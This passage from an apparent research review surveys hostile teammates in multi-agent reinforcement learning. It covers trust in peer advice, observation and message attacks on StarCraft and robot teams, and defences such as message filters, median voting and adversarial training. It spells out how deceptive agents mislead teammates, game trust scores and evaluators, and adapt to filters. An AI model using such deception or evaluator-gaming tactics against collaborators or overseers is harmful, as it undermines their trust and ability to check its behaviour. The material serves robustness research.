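The learner needs the estimate of future return because the hostile peer's advice caused no immediate loss. Agents had to reach a randomly chosen goal on the edge of a square grid, and they received no reward until they arrived. The hostile peer always recommended moving away from the goal. Suppose the goal is three steps away and gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. A step towards the goal leads to a return of 0.9² = 0.81 and a step away leads to 0.9⁴ = 0.66, but neither gives an immediate reward. If these are the learner's trust values and it has two suggestions to choose from, it follows the bad one 46% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 4% of the time at 0.05.

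A group with a hostile peer still learned faster than a lone agent. Much of this advantage came from the trust mechanism, since the group did substantially worse without it. When every agent was honest, the mechanism gave little or no benefit. On a 21 × 21 grid, agents that chose among suggestions at random averaged 68 over training, against 72 with trust and 46 for a lone agent. On a 27 × 27 grid, random choice did better than trust, at 69 against 58. An engineer who tested only honest groups could therefore conclude that the trust mechanism was not worth adding.

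Bad advice also did less lasting harm because the agents used off-policy algorithms, which learn the value of an action from its results, whoever suggested it. A learner that follows a hostile peer's advice and moves away from the goal wastes a step, but it learns that moving away is a poor choice and has no reason to repeat it. An imitation learner, trained to reproduce the actions it is shown, would learn to move away. The agents in *Peer Learning* train together but perform alone, so any habit they had learned from the hostile peer should have shown in their scores.

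The hostile peer was consistent, but a cleverer one could exploit the trust rule. Derstroff and colleagues set α to 0.99, so nearly all of the trust value comes from the latest update. A peer that turns hostile loses trust quickly, but one good suggestion restores it. Early in training, the learner can't tell good advice from bad, because its estimates of future return are close to zero everywhere. One of the three trust mechanisms pools everyone's experience in a shared ranking of peers. A traitor that could write false entries there might discredit honest peers, but the experiment tested only false suggestions.

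*Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021) deals with advisers that may be incompetent. Its learners rely heavily on an adviser at first and less as they improve, and a second algorithm evaluates the adviser before the learners use it. According to the paper, an adviser may be excellent in some states and poor in others. A hostile adviser could deliberately give good advice only in the states where it expects to be evaluated.

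*Differentially Private Malicious Agent Avoidance in Multiagent Advising Learning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) focuses on malicious agents that give false advice to slow down other agents' learning. The defence borrows from differential privacy, a way of publishing results from a dataset so that no single person's record changes them much. Formally, if two datasets differ in one record, the probability of any result may differ by a factor of at most e^ε, where the designer chooses ε.

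Differential privacy limits what a malicious adviser can do if one adviser's contribution counts as one record. With ε = 0.1, the adviser can change the probability of any choice by a factor of at most 1.11, and with ε = 1 by a factor of at most 2.72. The same limit applies to an honest expert, so a learner with stronger protection also gets less from good advice.

*More Than Privacy* (2020), a survey, explains how the defence filters out liars. The learner chooses advice at random, with a probability that rises steeply with the advice's score. An adviser that always lies gets low scores, so the learner seldom follows it. This reasoning depends on the adviser always lying. One that tells the truth 19 times out of 20 and lies when the stakes are highest may keep a high score.

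Advisers can also send their estimates of how good each action is, instead of recommending one. *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes such a method and explains that it lets the learner update its own estimates and still choose for itself. But a hostile adviser's false estimate goes straight into the learner's values, as in the consensus methods. If it makes a good action look bad, the learner may never try that action and find out that the estimate was false.

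### Learning from agents whose aims are unknown

Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, used a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average rewards. One social learner could see what the other agents chose but not what they earned, and it could not ask for advice. The others might be experts, beginners, agents with different tasks, or "opponents" that always chose the worst option for the learner.

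The learner trusts agents that are decisive and broadly agree with its own experience. It scores agent i by

Z(i) = Σ_a π_own(a) · π_i(a)^{1/c},

where π_own(a) is the probability, on its own evidence, that option a is best, π_i(a) is how often agent i has recently chosen a, and c is a constant. It then follows the agent with the highest score, blending that agent's choices with its own evidence. It scores itself in the same way, and relies on its own judgement if nobody scores higher.

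For example, suppose there are three options, c = 0.5, and the learner estimates from its own trials that the options are best with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An expert that chooses the first option 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time scores 0.49. An opponent that favors the third option just as strongly scores 0.08, and the learner itself scores 0.24. The learner therefore follows the expert and ignores the opponent. If it had no evidence of its own, it would give the expert and the opponent the same score. If unlucky early trials had left it confident that the third option was best, the opponent would have scored highest.

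The learner's own trials eventually correct such mistakes. Mirzaei and colleagues prove that if c is between 0 and 1, the learner ends up with the best policy, whether it is following its own judgement or an expert's. In their experiments with ten options, a learner whose only companion was an opponent or a random agent did about as well as one using Thompson sampling, a standard method for learning alone. An older social method did very badly with an opponent because it assumed that other agents' choices were probably good. The new learner also picked out the one expert in a group with three opponents and two random agents, and it gained from watching beginners no better than itself.

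The learner found it harder to dismiss an agent that always chose the second-best option. When an expert was also present, the learner still followed the second-best agent quite often in the early trials, before it was sure which option was best. Kazari and Dán's teams had a similar weakness against partly disguised attackers.

These opponents never adapted to the learner, unlike a patient traitor. The task had only one state, so a wrong choice lost the learner a little reward but never put it in a worse position. The method also ignores what opponents' choices reveal. If an agent reliably picks the worst of ten options, the learner could infer which one to avoid, and with only two options it could infer which one is best.

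### When a learner takes on a goal

Bad guidance from these hostile companions affected only the learners' beliefs about how to reach their goals. The learner in *Peer Learning* still pursued its own goal, and the bandit learner still tried to maximize its own reward. In the proof by Figura and colleagues, by contrast, honest agents adopt an attacker's objective because they average their estimates of the reward itself.

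A teammate can also change a learner's goal by paying it. *Deception in Social Learning* reviews methods in which agents reward one another to encourage cooperation, so that agent j receives

r_j = r_env + Σ_{i≠j} r_{i→j},

its reward from the environment plus whatever the other agents give it. The review argues that a deceptive agent could use these payments to lead others into policies against their own interests, although it reports no experiment of its own. Suppose the task pays the learner 1 for covering a goal, and a traitor pays it 1.5 for leaving the goal open. The learner leaves it open, and by its new reward that is the right choice. If the traitor departs and the learner keeps training, the payments stop and covering the goal becomes the better choice again. If the engineers freeze the policy first, the habit remains.

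One method in the review deducts any reward an agent gives to another from the giver's own reward. This version produced the most successful strategy among agents that were all alike. The deduction would deter a selfish agent from rewarding pointless favours, but not a traitor that aims only to do harm. A hard limit on how much any agent can give would work better against a traitor.

An agent that has copied a teammate's knowledge can look as if it has adopted the teammate's goal. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) simulated agents that searched for rewards in a space whose layout could change, either alone or while observing an expert. Simple forms of social learning gave the observers a sense of which places were valuable and how the space was connected, without their having to infer what the expert wanted, and this helped them in new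 conditions. So a learner that takes a new route to a hostile teammate's preferred location after the layout changes may only have learned to expect reward there.

A better test would be one where the two explanations predict different behavior. The experimenter would remove the hostile teammate, let the learner find that the corner gives no reward, and then offer it a small task reward for going elsewhere. If the learner had merely come to expect a reward in the corner, it should stop going there after enough unrewarded visits. If its reward estimates still contained the attacker's objective, it would keep returning and miss the task reward.

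## Experiments that attack teams after training

Most experiments with hostile teammates attack the team after training, so they measure how much one member can lower the performance of a team that can no longer learn.

### One soldier with corrupted observations

Lin and colleagues' *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports one of the earliest experiments that attacked a cooperative team after training. The team consisted of five StarCraft units fighting an equal force. The attacker did not control any of them, but it could alter what one of them, a long-range unit called a stalker, observed. The attacker first used reinforcement learning to find which of the stalker's actions would harm the team most. During the battle, it then changed some of the 96 numbers that the stalker observed, so that the stalker's own network chose those actions. The attack cut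 the team's win rate from 98.9% to 0%.

Corrupting one member's observations amounts to turning that member hostile. The team lost 10.65 points of reward when Lin and colleagues controlled the stalker's actions directly, and 10.62 when they corrupted only its observations. The other four units saw a teammate behaving in much the same way in both cases, so they could not have told the difference.

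The researchers also tried cruder ways of controlling the stalker. Their detailed results put the healthy team's win rate at 99.8%, slightly above the figure in their summary:

| What the stalker does | Team reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its own policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Acts at random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Takes the action its own network rates lowest | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Follows the trained harmful policy | 9.39 | 0% |

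Random actions alone reduced the team's reward by 84% as much as the trained policy did. A stalker that acts at random contributes little to the fight, so the team may have lost mainly because it had four useful units against five. The trained policy also worked largely by keeping the stalker out of the fight. The stalker hid until its team was almost dead, then approached the enemy and was usually killed while backing away. Occasionally it lured some teammates along, which is the only sign in the experiment that it made its teammates play worse. The experiment didn't test an idle stalker, so we can't say how much of the collapse the other four could have avoided.

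### Misleading teammates by behaviour alone

An agent's movements are part of what its teammates observe, so a hostile agent can mislead them without tampering with their sensors. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with three agents that had to cover three landmarks. Without an attack, the team covered 1.61 landmarks on average. If the three agents contributed equally, losing one would leave about 1.07. When an attacker with full knowledge of the team controlled one agent throughout, the average fell to between 0.49 and 0.57, depending on the attack. Losing one agent's contribution would therefore explain only about half of the fall. Some of the rest may come from collisions that no policy could have avoided.

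Random movement did as much damage as the planned attacks when the compromised agent misbehaved at every step, but planning mattered when the agent misbehaved less often. When it misbehaved at a quarter of the steps, an attack that looked for the actions that would most change what its teammates did next reduced the average to 1.01, while random movement reduced it to 1.31.

The recorded episodes show both kinds of loss. In one, the compromised agent walked away from the landmarks, which left the team one worker short. In another, it left a landmark just before a teammate reached one, and the teammate stood between two empty landmarks for the rest of the episode. The teammate could have covered either landmark, so this part of the loss was induced.

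A large change in what teammates do is not necessarily a harmful one. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, designed an attack that deals with this problem and with a flaw in the usual measure of influence. That measure is mutual information, which is how much the attacker's action reveals about a victim's next action:

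I = H(victim's next action) − H(victim's next action | attacker's action).

H stands for uncertainty, and both terms also account for the current state and the victims' current actions. An attacker can raise this number without influencing anybody. Suppose a hostile robot learns to turn left whenever its teammate is about to turn left. Its move then predicts the teammate's move perfectly, but the teammate would have turned left anyway. Since the victims' policies are frozen and the attacker's is not, the attacker can score well more easily by adapting to the victims than by influencing them.

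Li and colleagues therefore dropped the last term, which rewards the attacker for being predictive, and kept the one that depends on how the attacker's behaviour changes the victims' choices. They also added a second learner that, during training, proposes for each victim an action that would hurt the whole team in the long run. The attacker earns a bonus when its behaviour moves the victims towards those actions. The second learner adapts its proposals to how easily each victim can be influenced. In one battle, it proposed definite actions for the two marines that were easiest to sway and vaguer ones for a marine that was harder to influence.

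This attack did more damage than four alternatives in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. Six of the tasks were in StarCraft, and in the other six several agents controlled the joints of one simulated body. Three of the alternatives, including the attack of Gleave and colleagues, were designed for contests between two agents, and the fourth was designed for teams. Every attack controlled the same team member, so the loss of that member cannot explain the differences. In a battle of ten marines against eleven, the attacker split the team, so some marines met the full enemy force while others were still on their way. The marines also spread their fire over several enemies when they should have concentrated it on one. Putting the discarded term back weakened the attack, and in one task it then did less damage than the attack of Gleave and colleagues.

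The same study tested ten small wheeled robots, one of them hostile, that started scattered around an indoor arena and had to gather in one place. The researchers trained the attacker in simulation, froze it, and ran each method ten times on the real robots. The attacker scored higher when the robots were farther apart. On average, the new attack scored 5.43 more than the best alternative, a statistically significant difference.

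The attacker can raise that score just by leaving the group, so the score mixes the loss of a worker with harm to the others. Photographs of the robots' final positions help separate the two. Under the other attacks, the hostile robot left and the nine honest ones gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one of the nine honest robots left the group and joined the attacker, which is clear induced loss but only in that one robot.

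### Adding traitors to a full team

Adding hostile members to a complete team also rules out the loss of a worker as the cause of any decline. In *CuDA2*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained teams of six or eight marines to fight an equal number of enemies, then added one, two or three traitors to the marines' side. The traitors couldn't shoot the marines, but they could bump into them. Without traitors, the six-marine team won almost every battle under each of three training algorithms. Its win rate fell with one traitor and fell further with each additional one.

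Traitors trained only to reduce the marines' reward tended to run away. They had trouble learning because their own movements had little visible connection with the marines' score. Chen and colleagues added a bonus for pushing the marines into unfamiliar positions. If Φ(s) measures how unfamiliar the marines' positions are in state s, the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

When we add up the discounted bonuses over an episode, everything cancels except −Φ of the starting state, which the traitors can't change. The bonus therefore guides the traitors' learning without changing which policy is best for them.

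Traitors trained with the bonus collided with the marines at the start of the battle and then moved back and forth at the edge of their view. When there were two or three of them, they did more damage than traitors trained without the bonus. They also did more damage than traitors that stood still or moved at random, so extra bodies in the way don't explain the whole effect. Some of the loss may still have been unavoidable, because a marine shoved out of line needs time to return, whatever its policy.

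### How little an attacker needs to know

The attacker needed access to the stalker's network weights to corrupt its observations. The minority-influence attack did not require this access, but the attacker had to practise against the team in a simulator. The attackers in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) needed neither. They could slightly distort what the agents observed, but had no access to the agents' policies, actions, rewards or training environment.

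One attack, which could also read the agents' observations, used a network trained to predict each agent's observation from those of the others. It then chose small distortions of the observations that made the predictions as wrong as possible. The reasoning is that teammates coordinate by seeing the same things, so if each soldier sees a different enemy as the weakest, for example, they no longer concentrate their fire.

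The other attack had no read access. It added a fixed distortion for each agent, at right angles to every other agent's. For two agents chasing an object on a flat surface, this might make the object appear shifted sideways to one and forwards to the other.

Andam and colleagues tested frozen teams on 22 tasks in foraging, warehouses and StarCraft. In 6 of the 10 foraging tasks, at least one of their attacks matched or beat an attack that first learned to imitate the team from records of its observations and actions. The attack that could read observations needed as few as 1,000 recorded steps of them, and in two StarCraft tasks it was nearly as effective as one with full access to the policies. The attack that read nothing was less reliable, and in three StarCraft tasks it was hardly better than random noise.

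Return did not measure all the damage. In one foraging task, the largest distortions made episodes nearly four times as long. A warehouse team slowed that much would be expensive to run even if it finished every delivery.

Most of these tests distorted every agent's observations, so there was no honest majority for a bad member to mislead. But the attack with access to observations remained strong when applied to only half the team. Since a single member with corrupted observations can do as much harm as a hostile one, an attacker may be able to create harmful teammates while knowing very little about the team.

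### False messages from a selfish teammate

When teammates communicate, a hostile member can also mislead them through its messages. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) showed that an agent can learn to send misleading messages without being rewarded for doing harm. They trained cooperative teams to exchange messages, then replaced one member with an agent that learned to maximize only its own reward while the others' policies stayed fixed. This agent could send messages in only some of the runs.

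Two of the tasks rewarded agents for being the first to visit each free cell of a grid, and the third rewarded them for reaching assigned goals without getting in one another's way. The honest agents' average returns were:

| Task | Healthy team | Selfish member, silent | Selfish member, lying | After retraining with the liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering a grid with obstacles | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
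| Covering one side of a divided grid | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Reaching assigned goals | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

The silent runs show how much harm a member does by no longer cooperating, and the remaining harm comes from its messages. On the grid with obstacles, the honest agents lost 8.5 points each to its selfishness and another 13 to its lies. In the task with assigned goals, they lost 1.1 points to selfishness alone and 19.1 to the lies.

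The retraining results give a rare estimate of induced loss. The honest agents continued training beside the selfish member, which lied to them, and recovered 71%, 88% and 90% of the performance they had lost in the three tasks, so at least that much of the loss was avoidable. These percentages are rough because returns varied by several points from episode to episode.

By lying, the selfish agent got a return 112% to 229% higher than it got without messages. The researchers trained a separate network to decode the messages and found that honest agents accurately reported which cells they had visited, while the selfish agent sent false reports. In another test, where the agents worked in separate areas and did not compete for cells, the selfish agent's messages made no difference to anyone's return.

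### Filtering out false messages

In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, the malicious agent acts normally and changes only its messages. It still does its share of the work, so all the harm comes from how its teammates respond to those messages. Some harm is unavoidable, because even teammates who ignored the messages would lack the information an honest agent would have shared.

The researchers attacked three communication methods. In a hunting task with three predators, the team's return fell by 40% in one version and 33% in another. At the start of the attack, random noise in the messages did no obvious harm, so the damage depended on what the attacker learned to send. In a traffic task where cars cross a junction, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2%.

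The defence is a message filter. A detector estimates how likely each message is to be false, and a second network replaces suspect messages with an estimate of what the sender would normally have sent. In the traffic task, the filter raised the success rate from 87.2% to 96.4%. In a harder version, the attack lowered the rate from 94.9% to 88.8% and the filter raised it to 93.2%, but the results varied too much between runs to be sure of the recovery. In two StarCraft battles, attacks sharply reduced the teams' win rates, and the filter raised them to about 60% and 55%. Both parts of the filter were necessary, because cooperation did not recover when the researchers picked the suspect message at random or replaced it with a random one.

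The filter had two advantages it might lack in practice. First, its training used labels showing which messages were false. Second, the attacker built each false message by altering the true one and was penalized for large changes. An attacker that sent messages unrelated to the true ones would give the filter much less information for restoring the true message.

The filter is weaker against attackers that adapt to it. Retraining the attacker against a frozen filter in the hunting task cut the team's return by about 30% in one version and 20% in the other. Training the filter against a growing collection of attackers helped a little. In the hunting task, it raised the expected return from 40.7 to 41.8 in one version and from 31.9 to 35.4 in the other. With two liars in a team of four, the gains in two StarCraft battles were 2% and 8%.

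### Voting over subsets of messages

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, object that learned filters come with no guarantee, especially against attackers that adapt. Their defence trains each agent to act on a few randomly chosen messages at a time, without trying to identify the liar. In use, the agent works out what it would do with every possible subset of that size, then takes the most common action or, if actions are continuous quantities such as speed, the median.

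If an agent in a team of ten receives nine messages and considers them in pairs, it has 36 pairs. With two false messages, 21 pairs contain only true ones. These pairs are a majority, so the median of all the suggested actions must lie within the range that they suggest. With three false messages, only 15 pairs contain only true ones, and the guarantee no longer holds. Considering messages one at a time would tolerate four false messages, but the agent would make less use of its honest teammates because each suggestion would be based on a single message.

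When agents choose among discrete actions, the guarantee requires a stronger consensus. With two false messages, 15 of the 36 pairs contain at least one of them, so the winning action needs at least 16 votes to ensure that at least one came from a pair without a false message.

No choice of subset size can remove the need for an honest majority. The number of false messages C must satisfy

C < (N − 1)/2,

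where N is the number of agents. In a team of three, each agent hears from two others, so one liar is already too many. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023), which trains agents to estimate the reliability of each message, likewise describes the honest majority as the basis of the voting method.

Sun and colleagues tested teams of nine agents that collected food and teams of ten that managed stock. The attacker could learn which messages would most harm one chosen victim. With one or two false messages, the defended agent earned about as much as it did without an attack. With three, more than the defense is guaranteed to handle, it still earned more than an undefended agent. Under the strongest attacks, undefended agents sometimes earned less than agents that never communicated. At least that part of their loss came from acting on the false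 messages, since they could have earned more by ignoring every message.

The guarantee depends on honest messages suggesting similar actions. If only one robot can see a flooded aisle, the median will discard its warning, much as the consensus methods could ignore an honest member with an unusual reward. The median can also be a bad compromise: if half the honest pairs suggest steering left around an obstacle and half suggest steering right, the guaranteed range includes driving straight into it. The method protects only against hostile messages, so a hostile member can still block a doorway.

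### Exploitation without inheritance

The honest agents' policies stayed fixed throughout these attacks, except in the retraining stage of Blumenkamp and Prorok's study. Even the robot that left its group to join the attacker was following its original policy. Experiments with fixed policies can show that an attacker exploits what a team has already learned, but not that the team adopts the attacker's behavior or goal.

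The retraining stage comes closest to a test of inheritance, because the honest agents' weights changed while the liar was present. On the divided grid, they ended up earning 50.8, compared with 38.9 for a team trained without communication. This suggests they still used one another's messages and had learned to discount the false ones. The experiment did not test whether they would keep discounting messages from an honest agent that replaced the liar, or whether any of them had begun sending false messages themselves.

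## Experiments that train teams against simulated traitors and faults

Blumenkamp and Prorok's honest agents recovered most of their losses once they could practise against the lying agent. Similarly, in adversarial training, engineers train a team against simulated attackers before deployment so that it learns to withstand them. This can remove at most the induced loss, because practice cannot recover the unavoidable loss.

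### The training loop

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained single simulated robots this way. A second learner pushed the robot off balance and earned reward when the robot did badly. The resulting robots outperformed ordinarily trained ones even when nothing pushed them. For a team, the loop runs as follows:

1. Freeze the team and train an attacker that controls or disturbs some of its members. The attacker's reward is the negative of the team's.
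2. Freeze the attacker and train the team to earn as much as it can despite the attack.
3. Repeat.

The aim is to find the policy with the best worst case,

max_π min_π̂ E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, â_t) ],

where π̂ is the attacker's policy and â_t is the joint action after the attacker has made its changes.

The inner minimum ranges over every possible attacker, but the loop trains the team against only one at a time, so the finished team may withstand only the attackers it met last. Suppose the attacker in the three-goal example learns to feint at the left-hand goal, and the team learns to ignore feints there. The next attacker feints at the right-hand goal. While the team adapts, it no longer sees feints on the left and may forget what it learned about them.

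Training against a constant attacker causes a different problem. If the warehouse robot's partner is hostile on every training trip, the robot learns to carry alone. That is the right response to those trips, but they overstate the danger. When the robot later has an honest partner, it still carries alone and earns 8 when it could have earned 10.

### From small nudges to populations of attackers

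An early method for teams did without a separate attacker. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, trained each agent as if all the others were about to act slightly worse than they really did. Their algorithm, M3DDPG, extends MADDPG, in which each agent i learns an estimate Q_i of its return given everyone's actions. M3DDPG shifts agent j's action by

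ε_j = −α_j ∇_{a_j} Q_i,

a small step in the direction that lowers agent i's estimated return fastest. If a teammate moves at speed 0.5, each extra unit of speed is worth 4 points, and α is 0.01, agent i trains as if the teammate moved at 0.46. The method needs only one extra gradient calculation, but it applies only to continuous actions such as speeds.

Li and colleagues tested M3DDPG in four particle worlds where cooperating agents faced a declared opponent. They froze the agents and trained a new opponent from scratch to minimise the agents' reward. M3DDPG agents earned more than MADDPG agents in all four worlds. None of the tests included a traitor, and every task had an opponent, so there is no score for a team without an opponent. Small changes to teammates' actions improved the policies, even though the teammates were honest. But these changes explore only behaviour close to what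 the others already do, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that an opponent with a very different strategy may still beat their agents. A traitor that walks away from the team is an example of such a strategy.

Phan and colleagues (2020 and 2021) trained honest agents alongside fully hostile teammates by replacing randomly chosen team members with adversaries.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, keep an archive of attackers so that the team doesn't prepare for one and forget the rest. Each attacker can force at most K actions per episode. It chooses when to strike and which agent to target, and that agent then takes the action its own network rates lowest. In each generation, the algorithm picks attackers from the archive, favouring those that do the most damage, and trains them further. It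 also rewards them for striking differently from one another. A new attacker joins the archive if it differs enough from the most similar one there. Otherwise, the algorithm keeps one of the two at random.

The researchers compared this method, ROMANCE, with simpler kinds of training on six StarCraft maps. Averaged over the maps, the win rates were:

| Training | No attack | Random forced actions | New evolved attackers |
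|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 95% | 75% | 32% |
| Random forced actions | 96% | 76% | 53% |
| One trained attacker | 87% | 69% | 58% |
| Ordinary population of attackers | 94% | 80% | 70% |
| Evolved population (ROMANCE) | 96% | 83% | 83% |

On five of the six maps, training against a single attacker made teams perform worse when nobody attacked. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the pessimism of preparing for the worst case. Training against the evolved population of attackers did not, on average, make teams worse in the absence of attacks. It also helped when attackers exceeded the limit used in training. On one map, a team trained against 8 forced actions won 42% of its battles when attackers forced 14, while a team without this training won 3%.

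The attackers in the last column were new to every team, but they came from fresh runs of the method that had trained the ROMANCE team. That gave ROMANCE an advantage over the other methods.

In recorded battles, when an attack drew one unit away, an untrained team charged without it, while the ROMANCE team had learned to fall back and wait for it to return. Waiting makes sense because the attacker can force only a few actions. Waiting for a permanent traitor would waste time, because it would never come back.

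In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) get varied attacks from a single adversary by rewarding it for being unpredictable. Its "director" looks for changes in the agents' actions that would lower the team's reward, while keeping its choices as random as possible. Its "generator" then distorts what the agents observe to induce those changes. If one change would lower the reward by 10 points and another by 9.9, an ordinary attacker would always choose the first. With a typical weight on randomness, the director would choose each about equally often, so the team would train against both.

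Zhou and colleagues prove that the director's policy converges to a global optimum. In StarCraft and simulated driving, their teams outperformed earlier methods when observations were distorted in various ways, and did very well when they weren't distorted. The attacks corrupted honest agents' observations, so the tests don't show how the teams would cope with a hostile member that its teammates observe accurately.

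*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* questions whether training needs simulated attackers. It argues that searching for worst cases takes a lot of computation and can reduce robustness, and that people learn to cope with surprises without rehearsing every threat. Its method instead adds a penalty based on mutual information to ordinary training.

### Choosing when a fault strikes

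*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses timidity by penalizing each attack. Its method, MARTA, adds two learners to the team's training. At each step, a "Switcher" decides whether an agent should malfunction and, if so, which one. An "Adversary" then chooses the faulty agent's action, either at random or to do the most harm, while the other agents follow their own policies.

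The Switcher's reward at each step is −R, minus a penalty c if it triggers a fault. It therefore learns to trigger faults only where the expected drop in the team's return is greater than c. Suppose a fault lowers the team's return by 5 when a car is entering a junction and by 0.2 on an empty road. With c = 1, the Switcher triggers faults only at the junction. With c = 0, it also triggers them on the empty road, so the team is again training against a constant attacker. In the researchers' traffic task, the Switcher concentrated its faults at junctions and at the points where cars enter or leave. When it isn't clear what c should be, engineers can instead give the Switcher a fixed number of faults. It then tracks how many are left and learns to save them.

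Mguni and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one minimax value, which the team can guarantee itself and the Switcher can prevent it from exceeding. The proof shows that each update brings any two sets of value estimates closer together by at least a fixed proportion, so repeated updates converge to the same point. A version of Q-learning reaches that point with probability 1 if it stores a separate value for every situation. If the values are instead weighted sums of fixed features, the method still converges, with an error at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error those features allow, or about 7 times when γ is 0.99. These convergence results do not cover the deep networks used in the experiments.

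The simulated attacker receives a penalty of c for each fault it triggers. If c is 1, it never gains by triggering a fault that causes the team a loss of 0.9, so the team gets no practice against that fault. A real traitor faces no such penalty and could trigger the fault at each of 25 steps, for a total loss of 22.5.

The researchers added MARTA to two standard algorithms, value decomposition networks (VDN) and QMIX, which combines the agents' scores more flexibly. They compared average returns while faults were occurring:

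| Task | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | VDN | VDN with MARTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a traffic junction | −54.2 | −48.2 | −40.1 | −24.9 |
| Foraging | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Chasing a faster target | 395 | 480 | 347 | 420 |
| StarCraft, 3 marines | 1.14 | 2.45 | 2.57 | 5.57 |
| StarCraft, 8 marines | 4.18 | 4.57 | 5.08 | 5.58 |
| StarCraft, 5 mixed units | 4.87 | 6.08 | 6.05 | 7.31 |

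MARTA raised the average in every row. The largest gain, 117%, took the three-marine team from 2.57 to 5.57, which is still low if the researchers kept the benchmark's usual scale, where a perfect return is about 20. There were only three training runs, and the ordinary team's scores varied between runs by more than their average.

Timing accounted for much of the benefit. In the chasing task, training with a Switcher that had learned when to strike produced a much better team than training with one that struck at random. MARTA also beat M3DDPG in that task. Compared with EIR-MAPPO, the belief-based defence of Li, Guo and colleagues, MARTA did about equally well when one fixed agent was faulty, and better in all four environments when any agent could fail at any moment. That advantage is not surprising, because EIR-MAPPO assumes that a hostile agent stays hostile for the whole episode. The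 comparison is also weak evidence about traitors, because Mguni and colleagues designed MARTA for broken equipment, and they note that a strategic adversary may deliberately mislead its teammates.

The main results all come from tests with faults, so they don't show whether MARTA makes a team perform worse when all its members work properly. MARTA can slow training. In the traffic task, QMIX with MARTA performed much worse than plain QMIX at first and overtook it only later.

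### Breaking the links between teammates

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attack the team's coordination instead of its reward. At the start of each training episode, they split the team at random into a small group G₁ and a larger or equal group G₂. They then reduce the influence of G₂ on G₁, which they measure by mutual information:

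I(o′₁, a₁; a₂ | τ) = I(o′₁; a₂ | a₁, τ) + I(a₁; a₂ | τ).

Here o′₁ is what G₁ observes next, a₁ and a₂ are the two groups' actions, and τ is the history so far. To shrink the observation term, the attack blanks out the parts of each agent's observation that reveal most about the other group. To shrink the action term, it sometimes overrides G₁'s actions with the ones least connected to what G₂ is doing. The minority-influence attack described earlier instead tried to increase one agent's influence over the others.

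In StarCraft, the overridden marines retreat, and a medical unit leaves the wounded behind. Attacks that try to minimise the team's estimated return often make their victims move back and forth instead, because QMIX's estimates are unreliable for poor actions. The override attack also strengthens as the team improves, with the maximum probability of an override rising by a tenth whenever the team's success rate reaches 80%.

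Lee and colleagues tested several defences against one another's attacks, which Yuan and colleagues had not done. One of these, the Wolfpack attack, hijacks one agent and then goes after teammates, such as those that react most strongly. Averaged over six StarCraft maps, the win rates were:

| Team trained against | No attack | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One ally disabled |
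|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 97% | 68% | 40% | 6% | 25% |
| Evolved attackers (ROMANCE) | 98% | 89% | 64% | 14% | 40% |
| Wolfpack | 98% | 92% | 92% | 14% | 38% |
| Interaction-breaking | 99% | 93% | 86% | 86% | 80% |

Both older defences almost collapsed against the interaction-breaking attack, even though they did well against the attackers they had trained with. A good score against new attackers of a familiar kind is therefore poor evidence of safety against other kinds. Li, Mao and colleagues found much the same for disturbances in general. The interaction-breaking attack is unusually strong because it can blind the whole team, which no single traitor could do. Still, the trained team won 86% of its battles against it, so most of the other teams' losses were avoidable.

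The loss from an idle agent was entirely unavoidable in the three-goal example, but the last column shows that training can prevent most of it in some StarCraft battles. With five units on each side, an ordinary team with one unit disabled won none of its battles, while the team trained by Lee and colleagues won 82%. With eight marines a side, the figures were 13% and 87%. Nearly all of the loss in these two battles was therefore induced, because the ordinary teams had never learned to fight one unit short. With three marines a side, the trained team won only 25%, perhaps because two marines can seldom beat three whatever they do.

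These gains may be somewhat inflated. The researchers used tests with one ally disabled to help choose settings such as the maximum size of G₁, so the column for those tests is not a fully independent check. The results were also weaker in a more random version of StarCraft. On its three maps, the trained team won 78%, 52% and 77% of battles without an attack, and 49%, 33% and 50% under the interaction-breaking attack. Ordinary teams won 5% to 11% under the same attack.

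### Honest but unusual partners

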